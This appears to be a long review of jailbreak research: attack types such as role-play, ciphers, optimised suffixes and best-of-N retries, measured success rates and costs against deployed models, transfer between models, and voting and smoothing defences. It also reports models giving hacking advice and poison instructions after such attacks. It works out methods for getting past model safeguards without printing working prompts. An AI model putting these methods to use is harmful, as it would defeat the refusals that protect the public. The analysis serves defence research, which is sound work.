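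These explanations are compatible. Wei and colleagues studied what training rewards and covers, Qi and colleagues studied where its effects appear in the answer, and Arditi and colleagues studied how the model represents them. The last two groups worked with small or medium-sized open models from 2023 and 2024, so their percentages are weak evidence about the products that companies sell now.

### What the attacks exploit

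Xu and colleagues list 34 published attacks in their survey, all but six of them black-box. The attacks exploit a smaller number of weaknesses, and many exploit more than one.

**Framing and persuasion.** Some attacks present a harmful request as fiction, research or part of a role, so that a model trained to be helpful treats it as legitimate. In tests by Wei and colleagues, a popular role-play attack succeeded on 97% of requests with GPT-3.5 Turbo, 75% with GPT-4 and none with Claude v1.3. Developers can train models to resist a familiar framing, although Claude also refused a harmless request that used the same role-play. Xu and colleagues observe that attacks based on human-designed strategies tend to reuse the same patterns, which makes them easier to detect.

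**Encodings and rare languages.** These attacks rely on mismatched generalisation, and work only if the model can understand the disguised request. With one simple cipher, GPT-4 gave a harmful answer to 16% of the requests and an unclear reply to 62%. Wei and colleagues predicted that later models might read the cipher reliably, which would remove this accidental protection. They also doubted that refusals learned in one language would carry over fully to others. A filter is also limited by what it can read, and cannot flag harmful content in an encoding it does not understand.

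An attacker with access to a model's weights can use a program to search for an optimised string, which is text that makes the model more likely to begin its reply by complying. These strings often look like nonsense. In the HarmBench figures that Arditi and colleagues report, strings made separately for each request succeeded on 34.5% of requests with Llama-2 7B and 79.5% with Qwen 7B. A single string used for every request, which is one sense of "universal jailbreak", succeeded on 20.0% with Llama and 73.3% with Qwen. Some strings also work on models other than the one they were made for.

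**Long or multi-turn contexts.** An attacker may approach a harmful request gradually, so that no single message looks alarming, or surround it with a lot of other text. Wei and colleagues tested a prompt that placed the harmful request among unrelated ones, and it succeeded on 44% of the harmful requests with GPT-4 and 47% with Claude v1.3. The explanation by Qi and colleagues may apply here too, since a compliant answer is a more natural continuation of a conversation that already contains others. A judge that reads only the latest message misses most of such an attack.

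An attacker can try repeatedly, because a model that usually refuses may still comply occasionally and one success is enough. This takes many queries but little skill and no access to the model's weights.

### How repeated tries add up

If one sample is unsafe with probability p, all of N independent samples are safe with probability (1 − p)ᴺ. At least one is unsafe with probability

1 − (1 − p)ᴺ.

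If each try succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in N tries is 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ. For p = 0.01 and N = 100, this is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63, and an attacker reaches a 50% chance after 69 tries. For p = 0.001, the chance is only about 0.10 after 100 tries, but it reaches 0.63 after 1,000. Reducing p tenfold therefore means that an attacker needs about ten times as many tries for the same chance of success.

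*Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (Hughes, Price and colleagues, 2024) measured this on the same 159 HarmBench requests. A program made small random changes to the text of a request, sent it to the model, and repeated this until it got a harmful answer or had made N tries. People checked the answers that the automatic judge had flagged. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 0.6% of the requests when asked once without changes, 41% within 100 altered tries and 78% within 10,000. GPT-4o reached 50% within 100 tries, at a cost of about $9, and 89% within 10,000.

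Hughes and colleagues found that randomly altering the prompt worked better than sending the same request repeatedly. Over 500 tries on three leading models, the success rate was between 3.5 and 22 times as high with altered prompts. They think that the alterations help by making the answers more varied, and that no particular alteration matters much. The attack also succeeded on 52% of requests to a version of Llama 3 with a built-in defence called circuit breakers, compared with 94% for an ordinary Llama 3.1 model of the same size. Combining the method with an attack that exploits long prompts cut the number of tries needed to reach a 74% success rate on Claude 3.5 Sonnet from about 6,000 to 274.

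If every request had been equally difficult, a success rate of 41% after 100 tries would have implied 99.5% after 1,000, since 1 − 0.59¹⁰ ≈ 0.995, but the rate against Claude was only 78% after 10,000. Some requests succeeded almost at once and others hardly ever did, so the average chance of success on a single try can be misleading. If each of 100 requests has a 1% chance of success per try, an attacker can expect to succeed on about 63 of them within 100 tries at each. If one request always succeeds and the other 99 never do, the average is still 1%, but the attacker will never succeed on more than one.

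Hughes and colleagues found that a power law described the growth well. With ASR for the attack success rate,

−log(ASR) = a × N⁻ᵇ.

The two figures for Claude 3.5 Sonnet give b ≈ 0.28. Each tenfold increase in N multiplies −log(ASR) by about 0.53, so the success rate would reach roughly 88% after 100,000 tries. A curve fitted to the first 1,000 tries predicted the success rate for text at 10,000 tries with an average error of 4.4 percentage points, but the predictions were too low for the models that were easiest to break.

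The exact shape of the curve is disputed. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) reports that success does not follow a clean power law, and that an apparent acceleration at large N comes from the limited size of the test sets. It also notes that averaging over requests of different difficulty is well known to produce an approximate power law. A developer can use the curve to estimate how often a somewhat more persistent attacker would succeed, but should not trust it far beyond the measured range.

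*Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) points out that the formula assumes the N tries differ. Sending a model the same prompt 1,000 times at temperature 0 is in effect one attempt, so either the prompts or the target must have some randomness. The paper recommends checking this by counting how many of the N responses are distinct.

A prompt that works once often fails the next time. When Hughes and colleagues sent their successful prompts again, they got harmful answers only about 20% of the time. Their alterations to the prompts had raised the probability of a harmful answer without making it the most likely outcome. An operator who collected several answers to such a prompt would usually see mostly refusals, but showing the user every answer would make the attack easier.

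### Deployed models in 2025 and 2026

Recent tests of deployed models measure the effort needed to find a universal jailbreak. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025), who heads AISI's red team, uses the term for a method that reliably gets past a model's safeguards throughout a harmful project, which may take many exchanges. Such a method works across requests, though possibly on only one model, so getting a chatbot to say something offensive once does not qualify.

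AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* covers models released up to October 2025. For certain kinds of malicious request, experts needed 40 times as much effort to break one model as to break another released six months earlier. Davies gives the times as 10 minutes for the earlier model and 7 hours for the later one. AISI still found vulnerabilities in every system it tested.

Davies reports that jailbreaking took about 5 hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content, so a single figure for a model can hide large differences between types of misuse. Open-weight models were about 15 times easier to jailbreak than closed ones. More capable models were not much harder to jailbreak, since capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in resistance (R² = 0.097). Davies attributes the improvement in resistance to engineering work on safeguards, which fits the earlier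 argument by Wei and colleagues that scale alone would not help.

AISI continued to break new systems in 2026. In February it announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. In May, The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reported that Davies and his colleagues got hacking advice from OpenAI's newest ChatGPT in about six hours. The article also describes an unnamed system that at first refused to explain how to make a lethal mixture but gave detailed instructions after an algorithm sent it thousands of prompts.

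In July 2026, the research nonprofit FAR.AI published a comparison of four leading models. The testers combined more than 60 publicly known techniques into 1,500 attacks on each model, covering weapons and cybersecurity (*FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard*, 2026). They counted an attack as universal if it worked on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in one area.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert-guided combinations | Cost of finding one |
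|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | About $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | About $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Above $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Above $14,200 |

The zero success rates against Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol are a change from 2024, when simple attacks worked on nearly everything AISI tried, but they do not mean that the two models are secure. FAR.AI describes its test as a minimum standard, and AISI's experts write custom attacks, which are harder to withstand than combinations of known ones. Even for random combinations of the same kind, no successes in 1,000 attempts is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 0.3%. At that rate, another 1,000 attempts would have a 95% chance of producing at least one success. An attacker could also take the same request to one of the other two models, where FAR.AI found a working attack for less than $300.

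## Whether different models fail on the same attack

When an operator runs several models together, an attacker needs a single prompt that gets past enough of them. The less often the same attack works on several models, the harder it is to find such a prompt.

### What independence would give

Let pᵢ be the share of attacks that make model i give an unsafe answer. Models fail independently if an attack's success against some of them gives no information about its success against the others. The share of attacks that succeed against all k models is then p₁ × p₂ × … × pₖ.

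Suppose each of three models fails on 20% of attacks. If their failures are independent, all three fail on 0.2³ = 0.8% of attacks, and at least two fail on 3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³ = 10.4%. If they fail on exactly the same attacks, both figures are 20%, and three models cost more to run than one without being any safer. The same arithmetic applies to judges that miss the same answers and to filters that miss the same prompts.

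A defence that combines several models can work even if their failures are not fully independent, as long as few attacks beat enough models at once to defeat it. That number depends on how the defence combines the models' decisions. A majority vote of three models fails when two of them fail, but if any one model can block an answer, the defence fails only when all three do.

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, explain why independence is unlikely. They studied systems in which several programs, written separately from one specification, vote on each result. Let θ(x) be the share of all possible programmers whose program would fail on input x. If an operator picks two programs at random, both fail on x with probability θ(x)². Averaged over inputs, the rate of joint failure is

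E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ).

The first term is how often the programs would fail together if their failures were independent, and the second is the variance in how hard the inputs are. The variance is zero only if every input is equally hard. Otherwise, even programmers who never communicate will, on average, write programs that fail together more often than the first term alone predicts.

For jailbreaks, θ(x) is the share of models on which attack x succeeds. In each row of this table, a randomly chosen attack succeeds on a randomly chosen model 20% of the time, and the operator picks three models at random.

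| The attacks | At least two of three fail | All three fail |
|---|---|---|
| Every attack beats 20% of models | 10.4% | 0.8% |
| Half beat 40% of models, the rest none | 17.6% | 3.2% |
| A third beat 60% of models, the rest none | 21.6% | 7.2% |
| A fifth beat all models, the rest none | 20% | 20% |

In the third row, a majority vote is worse than a single model. When an attack succeeds against more than half of all models, a majority vote usually fails too, and adding models makes failure more likely. A rule that lets any model block an answer still helps, but it also blocks more harmless answers. In the last row, the successful attacks are universal, meaning that they work on every model.

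These figures are averages over randomly drawn attacks, but an attacker can choose which ones to use. In the third row, someone who knows which third of the attacks work would beat the majority vote 64.8% of the time.

### The precedent in software

Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs from one specification for a system that uses radar data to decide whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. The students were told not to discuss the project with each other, and each program had to pass 200 tests.

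Knight and Leveson then ran the programs on the same million random inputs. Six programs never failed, and 23 were correct more than 99.9% of the time. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs. If failures had been independent, this would have happened on about 127 inputs, according to a calculation in Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). On two inputs, eight programs failed together.

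Using students from different universities did not prevent this. One program from Virginia failed on 323 inputs, and one from California failed on 936, including all 323 that the Virginian program failed on. If the failures were independent, the expected number of shared failures would be less than one. Some of the mistakes came from difficult geometry. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong results in borderline cases when the arithmetic has limited precision.

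Some supporters of the method criticised the experiment. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, the two researchers accused these critics of inaccuracy. The original paper had rejected the independence of failures only for this one problem. It warned that a vote may be less reliable than theory predicts, but did not conclude that voting is useless.

Forty years later, *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI systems that write code. Combinations of five coding tools, 23 models and three programming languages produced 69 programs, of which 48 passed the 200 tests. At least two of these 48 failed together on 429 of a million inputs, compared with about 115 expected if the programs failed independently. The most common mistake was to calculate the circle through three points when the specification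 required the smallest circle containing them. Using different tools helped only a little. Among pairs in which both programs failed at least once, 65% of same-tool pairs failed on exactly the same inputs, compared with 55% of different-tool pairs.

Voting still reduced the average number of failures, from 387 for a single program to 131 for a majority vote of three. Of the possible groups of three, 68% never failed, compared with 56% of single programs. But more than half of all the single-program failures came from one bad program, which two good ones could outvote. Voting removed the mistakes that only one program made, but almost none of the shared ones. The groups that did fail averaged about 416 failures each, close to the 419 inputs on which at least two programs failed together in each of the three languages.

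### Evidence that attacks transfer

An attack transfers when it was made for one model but also succeeds against another. Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, measured transfer among 20 open-weight models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters. They applied 33 jailbreak techniques to each of 313 harmful requests, giving 10,329 prompts, and collected ten answers to each prompt from every model. GPT-4o-mini scored each answer from 0 (safe or irrelevant) to 1 (fully helpful with the harmful request). They defined an attack's strength against a model as its average score over the ten answers, and counted the attack as successful against a target model if at least one of the ten scored 0.5 or more.

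The researchers measured the similarity of two models with 10,000 harmless prompts, so that refusals would not affect the result. They recorded each model's activations at the last token of every prompt, about four fifths of the way through the model's layers. For each prompt, they found the 100 other prompts with the closest activations in the same model. The similarity of two models is the number of these neighbour relations found in both, divided by the number found in at least one. If the two models agree on 50 of the 100 neighbours of every prompt, their similarity is 50/150, or about 0.33. The researchers rarely saw values above 0.5, which corresponds to agreement on about 67 neighbours.

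They then measured how well an attack's strength against model A predicts its success against model B. The measure is the probability that a randomly chosen attack that works on B was stronger against A than a randomly chosen attack that fails on B. It is 0.5 if strength against A doesn't help predict success against B, and 1 if it predicts success perfectly. For each pair of models, they averaged the values for A to B and B to A.

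No pair of models with high similarity had low transfer, but pairs with low similarity varied, and some had high transfer. High similarity is therefore a good reason to reject a pair, but low similarity is not enough to accept one. Similarity and transfer were much more closely related among models with at least 14 billion parameters.

The measure doesn't give the rate at which two models fail together. Suppose model A fails on 20% of attacks and model B fails only on the 1% that are strongest against A. An attack's strength against A then predicts perfectly whether B fails, but both models fail on 1% of attacks. That is five times the 0.2% expected if their failures were independent, though still far below A's 20%. The experiment does show that attacks that are strong against one model tend to be strong against similar models, which is the variation in difficulty that Eckhardt and Lee describe.

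Similar models could also share weaknesses for some other reason, such as similar safety training. To test whether similarity itself matters, Angell and colleagues changed it by distillation, which trains one model, the student, to imitate the answers of another, the teacher. They used three pairs from different families and trained each student on its teacher's answers to 52,000 harmless instructions, without giving the teacher any harmful requests. They also trained each student on its own refusals of harmful requests so that it would not forget how to refuse.

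Similarity rose most when Gemma-2 27B taught Qwen-2.5 14B, from 0.28 to 0.42, which is like going from 44 shared neighbours in every 100 to 59. It rose by 0.10 to 0.12 in the other two pairs. After training, attacks that were strong against the student worked better on the teacher in all three pairs and at every strength threshold the researchers tried. Strings optimised against the trained students also transferred better than strings optimised against the original students.

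Training a student model on another model's harmless answers can therefore give it more of that model's weaknesses. The evidence that similarity is the cause is weaker, because imitation changes a student in many ways at once, and transfer did not closely track similarity during training. The evidence also comes from only three pairs of models, each trained with one set of settings. An operator who combines two companies' models may get less protection if one model learned from the other's answers.

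The conference version of the paper, *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations*, adds that persona attacks transfer between models far more often than cipher attacks. Its explanation is that persona attacks use natural language, which models represent in similar ways, while ciphers exploit quirks of particular models. Differences in how well models read ciphers may also contribute.

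### Evidence that transfer is uneven

Two models from the same developer can respond differently to an optimised string. In *Understanding and Enhancing the Transferability of Jailbreaking Attacks*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) examined an attack made for Llama-2-7B-Chat that failed on Llama-2-13B-Chat. They removed parts of the prompt one at a time and measured how much each removal changed the model's reading of the user's intent. The added string accounted for 63% of the total effect on the 7B model, compared with only 35% on the 13B model. On the 7B model, it drew attention away from the words that revealed the harmful aim. Swapping the string's two halves reduced its share on the 7B model to 40%.

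Lin and colleagues conclude that the search had fitted the string too closely to one model's weights. They designed an attack to avoid this and report that it transfers better. Poor transfer can therefore be a limitation of the attack, which a better attacker may overcome, rather than a lasting difference between the models. *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes* (2025) cites earlier work on image recognition in which different models were vulnerable to the same attacks because they had learned similar fragile features.

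*Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes attacks on a model's input from attacks on its internal representations. In its simplest case, a network turns an input x into a list of numbers φ(x) and outputs w · φ(x), where w is a list of weights. A second network rotates these numbers and adjusts its weights to compensate, so both networks give the same output for every input. An attack that changes x therefore works equally well on both. But an attack that adds δ directly to the internal numbers changes the first network's output by w · δ and the second's by w · (Qδ), where Q reverses the second network's rotation.

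With w = (1, 0) and δ = (1, 0), the attack changes the first output by 1. If Q is a quarter turn, Qδ is (0, 1), and the second output doesn't change. For the strongest attack of a given size and a random rotation in H dimensions, the average effect on the second network is about √(2/(πH)) of the effect on the first. This is about 1.2% for H = 4,096, the number of dimensions in Llama 3 8B.

Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that real models differ by more than a rotation, so they also tested the idea on language models. They optimised 80 lists of numbers, which need not correspond to real words, to go in front of a prompt. These lists could jailbreak the model they were made for but almost never worked on independently developed models. They did transfer among 13 versions of one 3-billion-parameter Llama model, made by fine-tuning it on three datasets and saving it at different stages. The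 results varied a lot between attempts, even on the original model, which limits how much can be concluded from them.

Text attacks gave a different result. The team optimised each string against two vision-language models and tested it on 14 others, without images. A single string succeeded on 0 to 100% of requests, depending on the target. Strings seemed to transfer better between systems built on the same language model, while sharing an image component made little or no difference.

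These results are consistent with those of Angell and colleagues because the two teams measured similarity differently. Rotating all of a model's activations leaves every prompt with the same neighbours, so it does not affect Angell and colleagues' measure. But it can greatly change the measure used by Gupta and colleagues, who compared activations directly and found similarities below 0.05 for independently developed models and above 0.9 for the fine-tuned versions. Two models can organise prompts similarly but use different internal coordinates. They may then share weaknesses to text attacks, even if an internal attack on one fails on the other.

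This is of little help to a chatbot operator, because users type text and cannot directly change the model's internal representations. It may matter more for images. Gupta and colleagues argue that a picture acts much like such a change in models that attach an image component to a language model. This would explain why two earlier studies found almost no transfer of image jailbreaks. A group of such models may therefore resist an attack hidden in a picture better than one written in words.

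### Choosing the members

Copies of one model with different system prompts are the least promising group, because they share all their weights. Their answers can still differ by chance. Angell and colleagues found that, for nearly one in five attack prompts, ten answers from the same model included both the lowest and the highest possible score. Combining several answers may block such an attack. For most prompts, however, the scores varied little or not at all, and combining answers can't help when the model answers harmfully every time.

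Fine-tuning copies of a model on different data doesn't stop them from failing on the same attack either, since even attacks on internal representations transferred among the 13 versions of Llama. Training a model again from a different random start may not help much more. Gupta and colleagues trained ten image classifiers that differed only in their random seed, and attacks on the images transferred among them with little or no loss.

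Using different sizes of model from one family helps only slightly. Moving from 7B to 13B stopped the string that Lin and colleagues examined, but a persona written in ordinary language doesn't depend on one model's exact weights. In the experiment by Angell and colleagues, distillation within a family had almost no effect on similarity. They say this is partly because such models often have the same training data or one has learned from another.

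Models from different developers are a better choice, particularly if their weaknesses differ. For two groups of models with difficulties θ_A and θ_B, the rate of joint failure is

E[θ_A θ_B] = E[θ_A] × E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B).

The covariance is negative if attacks that work against one group tend not to work against the other, and the models then fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent. Littlewood and Miller extended Eckhardt and Lee's theory to programs developed by different methods, and showed in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* that such diversity reduces simultaneous failures.

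In 2023 tests by Wei and colleagues, a role-play attack succeeded on 97% of requests with GPT-3.5 Turbo and none with Claude v1.3, while an encoding attack succeeded on 3% with GPT-3.5 Turbo and 38% with Claude. If an attacker used each technique half the time, the average success rate would be 50% against GPT-3.5 Turbo and 19% against Claude. If the models failed independently, both would fail on 9.5% of attempts, but in this case both could fail on at most 1.5%. Part of this protection existed only because GPT-3.5 Turbo couldn't read the encoding, so it may not last.

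Different training data might make models less alike, but none of these experiments varied the main training data while keeping everything else the same. Developers also train on much of the same internet text. Gupta and colleagues discuss a hypothesis that models' representations become more alike as the models grow. If the hypothesis is right, combining models from different developers will provide less protection over time.

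Diversity is also a poor reason to give weak models a vote. Suppose one model fails on 1% of attacks and two others fail on 60% each. Even if all three fail independently, a majority fails on about 36% of attacks, so the strong model is much safer alone. If any member can block an answer, the failure rate drops to 0.36%. This matters in practice because FAR.AI found large differences between leading models in July 2026.

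An operator can check a proposed group of models by running the same attacks on every member and counting joint failures, as Knight and Leveson did. If two models each fall to 200 of 1,000 attacks, about 40 attacks would beat both if their failures were independent. If 150 beat both, the second model stops only a quarter of the attacks that beat the first. The similarity measure from Angell and colleagues could rule out some pairs without running any attacks, but only if the operator can read the models' activations. A low count of joint failures is evidence only about the attacks tested, and an attacker can search for a new attack that beats every member.

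## Voting over altered copies of the prompt

An operator with only one model can still take a vote among its answers to altered copies of a prompt. Robey and colleagues based SmoothLLM, their 2023 version of this defence, on randomised smoothing. That method adds random noise to many copies of an image, has a classifier label each copy, and returns the most common label.

### How SmoothLLM works

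The operator chooses the number of copies N, the percentage q of characters to change, and a threshold, usually one half. When a prompt arrives, the software:

1. makes N copies and changes q% of the characters in each, at random;
2. has the model answer every copy;
3. has a judge label each answer as jailbroken or safe;
4. compares the share of jailbroken answers with the threshold;
5. returns a jailbroken answer if the share is above the threshold and a safe one otherwise, picking at random among the answers with that label.

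A tie counts as safe, so with ten copies an attack succeeds only if the judge labels at least six answers as jailbroken. The software can replace characters at scattered positions (a swap), replace a run of neighbouring characters (a patch) or insert new ones. The changes can fall anywhere in the prompt because the software can't detect where an attack string begins, or whether there is one.

SmoothLLM sometimes has to return an answer labelled jailbroken, because the label can apply to harmless answers. Robey and colleagues sometimes used a keyword judge, which labels any answer without a refusal as jailbroken, even a cake recipe. If someone asks for the recipe, all ten answers are labelled jailbroken and SmoothLLM returns one of them. The vote is therefore between refusing and answering, and SmoothLLM works only if the model itself refuses most of the altered copies. An operator whose judge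 reliably recognised harmful answers could block them without a vote.

### Why optimised strings are fragile

Robey and colleagues designed SmoothLLM to defend against optimised strings, particularly those made by a search program called GCG. These strings succeeded on 98% of harmful requests with Vicuna and 51% with Llama 2. Randomly changing 10% of a string's characters reduced the success rate to below 1% for some kinds of change. GCG uses about 256,000 queries to fit a string to one model's exact tokens, and a single changed character can split a word into different tokens.

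The strings in GCG prompts may contain instructions that the model can process but people can't read, and changing a few characters may garble those instructions. In *Defending Large Language Models Against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing*, Ji, Hou and colleagues (2024) had Vicuna paraphrase 100 GCG prompts and recognised a familiar strategy in 83 of the results, such as asking for the answer in a particular format. They also showed people an answer and two paraphrased prompts, and asked which prompt had produced the answer. People chose correctly 74% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

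An attack prompt written in ordinary language doesn't have this weakness, because a few typos don't change its meaning. In the PAIR attack, one language model writes such prompts and revises them until the target complies. With ten copies and 5% of characters changed, SmoothLLM reduced PAIR's success rate from 82% to 47% on Vicuna and from 50% to 25% on GPT-4. On the same requests, it reduced GCG's success rate on Vicuna from 58% to 1%.

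### What the vote adds

Let α be the probability that the judge labels the answer to one altered copy as safe. If the N copies are independent, the defence succeeds with probability

Σ C(N, t) × αᵗ × (1 − α)ᴺ⁻ᵗ, with the sum running over t from N/2 (rounded up) to N.

C(N, t) is the number of ways to choose t of the N copies. The table shows the result for different numbers of copies.

| Chance that one copy is safe (α) | 2 copies | 10 copies | 100 copies |
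|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.36 | 0.03 | Almost 0 |
| 0.4 | 0.64 | 0.37 | 0.03 |
| 0.6 | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.98 |
| 0.8 | 0.96 | 0.994 | Almost 1 |

As with a vote among different models, voting makes the more common result even more likely. If an attack survives the changes in 60% of copies, ten copies protect less well than one, and a hundred give almost no protection. Two copies do comparatively well because a tie counts as safe, so a single refusal blocks the attack. This helps explain why two copies, each with 10% of characters swapped, reduced GCG's success rate on Vicuna from 98% to 13.9%.

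The same arithmetic applies to harmless prompts. If the model wrongly refuses 10% of the altered copies of one, the user gets a refusal 19% of the time with two copies and about 0.2% of the time with ten. More copies therefore reduce over-refusal as long as the model refuses fewer than half of them.

A vote should also slow an attacker who relies on repeated tries. If every altered copy of a prompt had a 20% chance of a harmful answer, as successful prompts did when Hughes and colleagues sent them again, a vote over ten copies would let through 0.6% of attempts. But an attacker who sent the prompt 100 times would still have a 47% chance of getting at least one harmful answer.

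### The assumption behind the guarantee

To turn the formula into a guarantee, Robey and colleagues need a value for α. They get one by assuming that the attack string is k-unstable, meaning that the jailbreak fails if at least k of the string's characters change and succeeds otherwise. Suppose the prompt has m characters, of which s belong to the string, and the software swaps M characters. Then

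α = Σ [C(s, i) × C(m − s, M − i) / C(m, M)] × r(i), with the sum running over i from k to the smaller of M and s.

The part in square brackets is the probability that exactly i of the swaps fall within the string. The factor r(i) is the probability that at least k of those i swaps change the character, since a random replacement can match the original. It is usually close to 1 with an alphabet of 100 characters. Robey and colleagues print C(M, i) instead of the correct C(s, i), which would make the probabilities add up to much less than 1.

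For the Llama 2 attacks, the average prompt had 168 characters, about 96 of them in the attack string. At q = 5%, the software swaps eight characters. If two changes are enough to break the attack (k = 2), α is about 0.99 and a vote of ten almost never fails. If it takes five, α is about 0.51 and the vote succeeds 66% of the time. If it takes eight, α is about 0.01 and the vote almost always fails. Raising q to 10% increases α for k = 8 to 0.79 and the vote's success rate to 99%, but an operator facing a new attack doesn't know k.

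The guarantee also assumes that the copies are altered independently and that the judge labels replies correctly. Independence is the guarantee's safest assumption, because the software draws each set of changes separately. The judge did make errors. When the software changed 20% of the characters, models sometimes replied that the question made no sense, and the keyword judge counted these replies as jailbreaks. Such errors make the defence look worse than it is, but a judge that missed harmful answers would make it look better than it is.

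The assumption also covers only changes to the string, but SmoothLLM alters the harmful request too. A misspelt request may confuse the model, but it may also be less likely to trigger a refusal. Hughes and colleagues built their attack on random alterations to the request, which is a reason to test the assumption.

### A weaker assumption

Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, tested whether enough changes really do reduce an attack's success to zero. On 7-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 and Vicuna, success fell roughly exponentially as the number of changed characters increased, and there was no value of k at which it dropped straight to zero. They therefore call a string (k, ε)-unstable if, once at least k of its characters have changed, the probability of a jailbreak is at most ε. This gives a lower bound:

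α ≥ (1 − ε) × (probability that at least k swaps fall within the string).

In one worked example, an operator who wants to block GCG attacks on Llama 2 at least 95% of the time sets ε at 0.05. The curve fitted to the measured success rates, 0.292 × e^(−0.376k) + 0.013, first drops below 0.05 at k = 6. Changing 10% of a 240-character prompt that includes a 100-character string means 24 swaps. The probability that at least six of them fall within the string is 0.98, so α is at least 0.95 × 0.98 ≈ 0.93.

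Kumarappan and Mehrotra recommend ten copies for this operator. According to their formula, the defence would already succeed against 99.5% of attacks with two copies, and with ten it would fail against about one in 50,000.

That figure is too optimistic to rely on, because the fitted curve averages over many attacks, while each vote is on a single attack. Suppose 95% of strings always fail after six changes and the other 5% never do. The average success rate is still 5%, but the vote blocks only 95% of the attacks, however many copies the operator makes. The curve levels off at 1.3% instead of zero, which may mean that some strings still work after any number of changes, although mistakes by the judge could have the same effect. An operator would have to measure ε separately for each string to rule out such strings.

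The certificate also assumes that the attacker doesn't adapt to the defence, and its values of k and ε apply only to the attack and model they were measured on. Kumarappan and Mehrotra note that PAIR would need a higher k for the same ε.

### Guarantees that don't depend on fragility

Randomised smoothing for images adds Gaussian noise, small random amounts that follow a bell curve, to every pixel. This can guarantee that no change below a certain size alters the result. Text has no direct equivalent, and *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) describes finding a suitable way to generate noisy prompts as an open problem.

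*Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (Cheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a defence that hides a random selection of the user's tokens in each copy. If all of the attacker's tokens are hidden, the copy matches one made from the prompt before the attack, so the model responds the same way. Let ρ be the probability that this happens. According to the paper's proof, the vote can't change if the leading label was ahead by more than 2(1 − ρ) before the attack. A lead can't exceed 1, so ρ must be greater than one half for this guarantee to apply.

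Hiding must therefore remove most of the prompt to protect against even one changed token. Cheng and colleagues recommend keeping 70% of the tokens, which makes ρ only 0.3 for a single change, yet they report that this setting protects against 14.6 changed tokens on average. Their theorem requires a lead of only 1 − 2ρ, which doesn't follow from the proof, so the claimed protection is unsupported and the paper's measured results deserve little weight.

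### Rewording the prompt

Changing characters also makes answers to harmless prompts less accurate. With 5% of characters changed, Llama 2's accuracy on PIQA, a test of everyday physical knowledge, fell from 76.7% to 70.3% with patches and 64.3% with swaps, even with twenty copies. On OpenBookQA, a science test with four options per question, it fell from 33.8% to about 25%, the score expected from guessing. Robey and colleagues nevertheless describe the OpenBookQA scores as particularly close to those without the defence.

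SemanticSmooth, by Ji and colleagues, keeps the vote but has the model reword each copy in one of seven ways: correcting the spelling, putting the verbs in the past tense, using synonyms, translating into French, summarising, paraphrasing or changing the layout. A summary may leave out the fictional setting that made a harmful request look acceptable, while correcting the spelling of an ordinary question changes almost nothing. A small neural network therefore learns which rewording to choose for each prompt.

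In 2024, Ji and colleagues tested defended models with attacks made against undefended ones. On Vicuna-13B, SemanticSmooth reduced the success rate of PAIR from 100% to 20%, compared with 46% for SmoothLLM with swaps. The model's accuracy on InstructionFollow, a test of harmless instructions, fell from 46.8% to 44.2% with SemanticSmooth and to 18.7% with SmoothLLM. Llama 2's accuracy fell further with SemanticSmooth, from 44.7% to 31.1%.

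Much of the benefit came from choosing the right kind of rewording. When the software chose among the seven kinds at random, PAIR still succeeded on 44% of requests with Vicuna, only slightly fewer than with SmoothLLM. Ji and colleagues had trained the network on other prompts of the same kinds as those in these tests (GCG, PAIR and InstructionFollow). They had not trained it on AutoDAN, an attack that evolves hand-written jailbreaks, but SemanticSmooth still cut that attack's success rate on Vicuna from 100% to 26%.

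### Disrupting and then repairing

*Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing* (Lin, Niu and colleagues, 2026) combines the two approaches. The software damages each copy of the prompt with random changes to characters or words, then has a language model reword the damaged text. The changes break up an attack string, and the rewording turns the result back into normal language. The model being defended answers every reworded copy, and the software takes a majority vote. If most answers are refusals, the user gets one of them. Otherwise, the model answers the original prompt.

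Four models were tested against GCG, PAIR and AutoDAN-Turbo, which combines several jailbreak strategies. The table gives attack success rates and InstructionFollow accuracy for the newest model, Qwen2.5-7B. SemanticSmooth and disrupt-and-rectify both use a trained network to choose how to reword the prompt.

| Defence | GCG | PAIR | AutoDAN-Turbo | Accuracy on harmless instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
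| None | 19.4% | 32% | 60% | 61.6% |
| SmoothLLM | 12.0% | 24% | 53% | 31.3% |
| SemanticSmooth | 2.4% | 14% | 46% | 56.2% |
| Disrupt-and-rectify | 1.0% | 10% | 38% | 58.0% |

SmoothLLM stopped fewer than half of the successful GCG attacks on Qwen2.5, although it had stopped nearly all of those on Llama 2. Optimised strings are therefore not always as fragile as those Robey and colleagues tested. Disrupt-and-rectify did better on every measure, but AutoDAN-Turbo still succeeded against it on more than a third of requests.

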